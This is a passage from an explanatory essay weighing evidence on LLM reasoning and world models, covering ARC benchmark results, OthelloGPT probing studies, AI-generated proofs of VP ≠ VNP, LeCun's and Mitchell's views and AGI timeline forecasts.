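The models in the table could run Python code. When people produced a correct grid, they gave the intended rule 91% of the time, much more often than any of the models did on text. Judged by accuracy alone, o3 would have seemed to reason about these puzzles as well as people did.

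The real gap may be smaller. People never saw the numbers, so they couldn't use the same shortcuts. The 91% also leaves out the 19% of human rules that the researchers couldn't classify or didn't have. Under the extreme assumption that all of those were unintended, the human figure would be 74%, about the same as o3's. A model also may not have used its stated rule to solve the puzzle, although the rules matched the models' grids in more than 90% of the cases examined.

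Beger and colleagues' results show that accuracy can understate a model's ability as well as overstate it. It understated the models' ability when the puzzles were presented as images. Gemini gave the intended rule four times as often as it produced a correct grid. The models often identified the required change but got the size of the grid wrong or put an object in slightly the wrong place.

### The same tests on newer models

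A 2026 revision of that paper adds a small experiment with GPT-5.2. The team replaced the digits in ARC puzzles with symbols such as & and #, which should make no difference to anyone who has understood the rule. Average accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on the original ARC puzzles, and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version. GPT-5.2 apparently relied too much on the standard format, but it still solved most of the original puzzles when they were written in symbols.

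Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave five newer models a broader test. For each ARC puzzle, the model had to do five things, each in a fresh conversation:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge which of five new examples follow the rule
- invent a new example
- repair a faulty example
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

The models took these tests on 400 public ARC puzzles, which some had probably seen in training, and on 50 new ones.

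| Model | Public puzzles: correct grid | Public: all five tests | New puzzles: correct grid | New: all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 47% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 58% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% | 64% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% | 17% | 2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% | 24% | 1% |

Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time. Much of the rest may be ordinary unreliability. The researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything and tested it again. Five different tests exposed a failure 25.5% of the time, compared with 20.2% for five repeats of a single test, so varying the tests exposed failures only slightly more often.

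The more telling errors came after a model had written a program that handled all of a public puzzle's own examples. Across the five models, 16% of the new examples they then invented were wrong, as were 10% of their answers when working backwards. People make mistakes too, but nobody has measured how often they would pass all five tests, and most people can't write the program. The researchers also ran most of the models at low reasoning effort. The 1–8% figures are therefore good evidence that these models were unreliable on unfamiliar puzzles, but they don't show how far the models were from human ability.

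Evidence from the models' internal activity is more favourable to them. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested models with publicly available weights on 1,600 new puzzles. The best got 63% of individual grids right, but every model solved all ten test grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Yet the models' internal activity grouped puzzles by the operation involved, such as moving or recolouring an object, even when the rules differed a lot. The models seem to form general concepts but apply them inconsistently, and these are mostly not the concepts ConceptARC is organised around.

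### A network that learned Othello

The best-known evidence that predicting sequences can produce a world model comes from the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, OthelloGPT, on 20 million games, each written only as a list of moves such as E3, D3, C5, with no description of the board. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly, and the researchers wanted to know whether it was keeping track of the pieces.

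They trained probes, which are small separate programs, to predict the state of each square from the network's internal activity. Simple linear probes did badly. More powerful ones were about 98% accurate, but Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025) that this didn't impress her, because a powerful probe might be working out the board by itself from the list of moves.

Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, then had linear probes label the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, and their accuracy rose to 99.5%. When his team altered the network's internal record of the board, its predicted moves changed to match. Mitchell and collaborators tried to disprove Nanda's result but failed.

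In 2024 a group of student researchers found that OthelloGPT seemed to work out the board from many narrow rules, each covering a few squares. Mitchell therefore doubts that the network has the kind of abstract model a person would have, though she accepts that it represents the board and uses that representation. It couldn't easily switch to a 10-by-10 board, for example. She concludes that there is still no strong evidence of abstract world models in LLMs. However, in *Does AI Understand the World*, the deep-learning pioneer Andrew Ng calls the Othello work a compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models.

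They disagree partly about what counts as a world model. OthelloGPT keeps track of how each move changes the board, so training on sequences alone can teach a network some of what LeCun says LLMs lack. But Othello has only 64 squares and fixed rules, and modelling a kitchen or a company is much harder.

### Tasks and jobs

In *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell applies these points to forecasts such as Amodei's about software developers and Sam Altman's prediction that AI will replace 40% of human jobs by 2030. She objects that the forecasts rely on benchmarks, which have a poor record of predicting real-world success. She also objects that they treat a job as a collection of separate tasks, when most jobs require people to see how the tasks fit together and to adapt to unexpected events.

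Her example is radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. The shortage counts strongly against his advice, but it doesn't show whether AI can read scans as well as a radiologist, because a hospital may need radiologists for other parts of the job.

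The distinction between tasks and jobs might also explain some of the 69-year gap between the two forecasts in the survey by Grace and colleagues. But it is a weaker objection to forecasts that are already about whole jobs, such as the AI Futures Project's forecast for an "automated coder".

Mitchell also cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that no test can reproduce the messiness of real work, so nobody can forecast whether AI will automate a particular job. If they are right, nobody has a good basis for asserting Amodei's dates or for ruling them out.

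## What the evidence shows on the main points of dispute

AI systems can now solve some problems that nobody had solved before, which weakens LeCun's case and part of Mitchell's. But as LeCun says, they are still much worse with physical objects than with text and code. Even if LLMs alone can't become AGI, AGI may not be far off, and LeCun himself has suggested it could come within about a decade.

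### The case for AGI soon

Some researchers argue that a system can't predict text very well unless it understands what the text is about. In 2023, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever gave the example of a detective novel that stops just before the detective names the culprit. He argued that a system that can reliably predict the name must have followed the plot. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports a similar view from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google. He thinks language differs from chess because predicting the next word takes wide knowledge of the world, so a system that masters language can do many things nobody trained it to do.

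Adam Brown, a physicist at Google, defended this position in a debate with LeCun. According to The Decoder, he compared training to evolution, in which a simple rule (leave more offspring) eventually produced great complexity. In an LLM, the rule is to reduce prediction error. He pointed out that models had solved Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data and developed internal pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed. He saw no sign that progress was levelling off.

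Brown also answered LeCun's point that children learn from far less text. In Thoughtful Technologist's *Do LLMs Understand?*, a set of notes on the debate, he replies that chess programs play far more games than any person and still become superhuman. A system can therefore learn inefficiently and still become very good. But this works best for tasks like chess, where a program can play millions of games against itself, and less well for tasks like handling plates, where a robot breaks things as it practises.

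In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman says the company has "definitively answered" how far text models can go, and that they will reach AGI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, he told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

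Neither man is a neutral judge. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia supplied the chips that trained Astra and had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. Brown's argument gains a lot from the systems' results but little from the two men's announcements.

### New mathematics

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. OpenAI released another proof a few hours later, and both were written by AI systems.

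The determinant and the permanent are two similar calculations on a square grid of numbers, or matrix. For a two-by-two matrix with top row a, b and bottom row c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, Gil (2026) works out both for a three-by-three matrix of the numbers 1 to 9 and gets a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450.

Multiplying everything out is impractical for large grids because an n-by-n grid has n! terms, which is about 2.4 × 10^18 when n is 20. The determinant has a shortcut in which the number of additions and multiplications grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut.

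Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems both proved him right. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) gives the details in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as n^(c(log n)^(1/3)), where c is a positive constant. The exponent rises with n, so this bound eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 1/4 in place of 1/3. The best known method takes about 2^n steps, so the number actually needed could be much higher than either bound.

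Memorisation can't explain these proofs, because no earlier proof existed. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), nobody in more than forty years had shown that the permanent needs more than about n² log n steps. Another Chinese report, 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026), quotes Tom Gur of Cambridge University, who thinks the advance goes far beyond earlier techniques. The two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps.

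A lucky shortcut can't explain these results either. In Mitchell's ConceptARC experiments, a model could use the wrong rule and still produce the right grid. Valiant had already conjectured that VP ≠ VNP, so the answer would have added nothing without a valid proof. Anthropic's proof came with 73,000 lines of code in Lean, a program that rejects a proof if any step is invalid. Open problems also test AI systems the way Pfungst tested Clever Hans, with questioners who don't know the answer, and the AI systems passed.

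Unreliability matters less in mathematics than in most work, though, because a computer can check each proof and discard the wrong ones. A system that fails 99 times and succeeds once has still proved the theorem, whereas that failure rate would be unacceptable in accounting. The proofs are therefore strong evidence that AI can solve new problems when a computer can check the answers, but weaker evidence of how reliable it is when nobody can.

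LeCun accepts that LLMs are good at this kind of work. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Seoul in October that AI could prove theorems and pass professional exams. In another account of the event, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he attributes this to the predictable sequences in code and mathematics.

His explanation doesn't fit VP ≠ VNP well, since people had failed for decades to find the sequence of steps. He may only mean that proofs and programs use a limited set of symbols, but that puts no obvious limit on what an LLM can do with them. A better explanation is that computers can check the results, so developers can train a model on its own correct answers. If so, LLMs should keep improving at any task for which someone can build a reliable check.

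### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the ARC puzzles, is a set of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. People can solve all of the games. About 500 members of the public set the human standard. A system's score depends on how many levels it completes and how few actions it needs.

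Leading models were hopeless at it in May 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18%. Four months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up. In the standard version, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, OpenAI's software also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for each amount of reasoning:

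| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize, which runs the test, thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with notes alone. That seems harsh. People playing the games didn't have to forget their reasoning after each move, so the higher score is the fairer comparison. The lower score partly measures how well Astra selects what to write down.

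It also means earlier scores understated what models could do. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of the same two changes on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With the changes, it completed all six levels of one game, although no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. But the set-up can't explain the whole improvement, because Astra did far better than the spring models even with notes alone.

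With its reasoning kept, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI, even once AI could finish the games.

The way Astra played challenges LeCun's claim that LLMs can't predict how actions will change a situation and use those predictions to plan. Astra invented a compact notation for recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. In one game, its notes listed a sequence of coloured mechanisms to extend and retract. LeCun is wrong about games like these if Astra counts as an LLM. If its extensive reinforcement learning means it doesn't count, the leading companies have already moved beyond the systems he is criticising.

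Mitchell's position needs updating too. In March 2026 she said she didn't think LLMs yet had the kind of world models that people use to deal with novelty (Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*). Astra seems to have built such models for games that were new to it. Unlike most of life, however, the games have fixed rules, definite goals and no randomness. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

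Astra's results on other tests are uneven. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) lists scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. The tests differ in difficulty, so these percentages aren't directly comparable, but they show that a model that beats most people at unfamiliar games still fails at many computer tasks.

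### Cars, robots and the need for a body

In Seoul, LeCun pointed out that no car can yet drive itself everywhere a person can, although a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice. He said robots struggle with household tasks that a 10-year-old can do without training. In his debate with Brown, he proposed a definite test, saying an LLM would never be able to clear a dinner table and load a dishwasher.

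Driverless cars have advanced further than LeCun's remark suggests. Waymo carries paying passengers without a driver in several US cities, though only within areas it has prepared for. But Waymo needed years of development and an enormous amount of driving data to do this. That supports LeCun's claim that machines learn about the physical world inefficiently more than it supports any claim that they can't learn about it.

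Household robots are further behind. In 2025 the robotics company Figure released a video of its humanoid robot loading a dishwasher, controlled partly by a model that combines vision and language. This is some evidence against LeCun's "never", but a video chosen by the company doesn't show much about how the robot would do in an unfamiliar kitchen. LeCun's own V-JEPA 2 isn't ready to work in an unfamiliar kitchen either.

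LeCun is right about the gap, but it is less clear whether it matters for AGI, because so much valuable work is done on computers. He said in Seoul that, outside mathematics and software development, current AI mostly replays knowledge that people have already accumulated (박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Those exceptions are very large, and AI research depends heavily on both. Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, thinks this is clearly the last year in which people will do mathematics and theoretical computer science in the familiar way, a change that does not require robots.

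LeCun has also weakened the case for treating housework as a test of general intelligence. In a recent paper that Riley mentions, LeCun and his co-authors argue that people are not all that generally intelligent and that AI should be specialised. If human intelligence is itself specialised, handling dishes may just be one of our specialities. An AI that excelled at research could still change the world even if it couldn't do housework, though it would be less like us.

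### What counts as AGI

Part of this dispute is about what "AGI" means. Agüera y Arcas separates how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but not very good. By his definition, AGI arrived several years ago.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Those skills include loading a dishwasher, so a system without a body does not qualify, however good it is at mathematics. Metaculus's harder question also requires robotic abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers only non-physical work, so LeCun's point about robots is not directly relevant to it.

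It isn't clear which definition of AGI Brockman had in mind. The Next Web says he used the one in OpenAI's charter, which it summarises as systems generally smarter than humans, while AGI Society says he gave none. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he says Astra, the model before it or the one after it will cross "most people's AGI threshold".

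A definition of AGI can settle whether robots count, but not whether Astra could do an accountant's job for a year. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. That is a serious shortcoming by a strict standard, but an AI that does what an expert does, only faster, is close to what someone forecasting the automation of office work has in mind.

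### What follows for dates

LeCun was arguing about the route to AGI more than about the date. In March 2024, on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he expected human-level AI to take at least a decade and probably much longer. By that October his estimate was "several years if not a decade", and he wrote that he didn't disagree with Sam Altman, who had suggested a few thousand days. The October estimate implies about 2034 at the latest, well before the 2050 median in the Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey.

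Mitchell gives no date for AGI. She told Riley that people disagree strongly about timelines and about whether AI needs a new idea or just more scale, and she took this as a sign of how uncertain the future of AI is. Giving no date fits her argument that we have no good measure of progress towards AGI, since without one it's hard to say how much is left. It also means that an early arrival wouldn't prove her wrong.

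Amodei's forecast that AI would replace the work of all software developers by January 2027 is easier to check. With about seven weeks left, it looks wrong as stated, although he was right that the work would change a great deal. Brockman told Stratechery that software engineers are moving from writing code to directing AI agents, and that they are working harder than ever because time is wasted when an agent sits idle. OpenAI also moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems, which it probably would not have needed to do if its models could already do all the engineers' work.

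This is the difference between tasks and jobs that Mitchell stresses. But the deadline for Amodei's other forecast, that AI would do Nobel-level research in several fields within two years, is not until January 2028. AI is already doing research of that standard in mathematics.

People often take "LLMs alone are not enough" to mean that AGI is far off. This requires assuming that developers will stick to LLMs alone, that the missing piece will take a long time to find, and that LLMs won't help much in finding it.

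Developers have already extended LLMs with reinforcement learning, images, software tools and ways of keeping a model's reasoning. Nobody knows how long any remaining piece will take, though LeCun believes he knows what is missing and has founded a company on that belief. LLMs are already helping with AI research. Axios reports that other models played a significant role in supervising the training of OpenAI's Astra. Brockman says OpenAI's models also found improvements to the company's new chip that its engineers would never have got round to making.

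LeCun's side can fairly reply that if the missing piece has to come from experiments with robots, faster programming will help only so much, because someone still has to build the robots and wait for the experiments to run. That is a reason to expect physical skills to arrive later than desk work, but it doesn't make AGI distant under a definition that covers only desk work.

### Where LeCun and Mitchell part ways

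Mitchell told Riley that she agrees with LeCun that people are in many ways not that general, and that making sense of new situations takes something like a world model or a collection of them.

LeCun and Mitchell disagree about where human generality comes from. Mitchell thinks it comes more from our place in a society than from our individual intelligence. A doctor, for instance, relies on teachers, colleagues, textbooks and centuries of other people's discoveries. LeCun's 2022 design describes a single agent that learns how the world works and plans for itself. If Mitchell is right, a better world model wouldn't be enough to give one machine human-like generality.

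Mitchell's view doesn't clearly count for or against LLMs. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which gives them some of society's knowledge. But reading it is different from being part of a society, where other people correct you and you face the consequences of what you do.

They also differ on the role of the body in intelligence. Mitchell argued in 2021 that human thought depends on the body. She now says she is agnostic about whether intelligence requires one, though she thinks a body makes learning more efficient. LeCun argues more firmly that AI must understand the physical world, but he expects it to get much of that understanding from video.

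Tests like Mitchell's can be as difficult for LeCun's systems as for LLMs. LeWorldModel mostly failed when the background changed colour, which is the kind of weakness she looks for.
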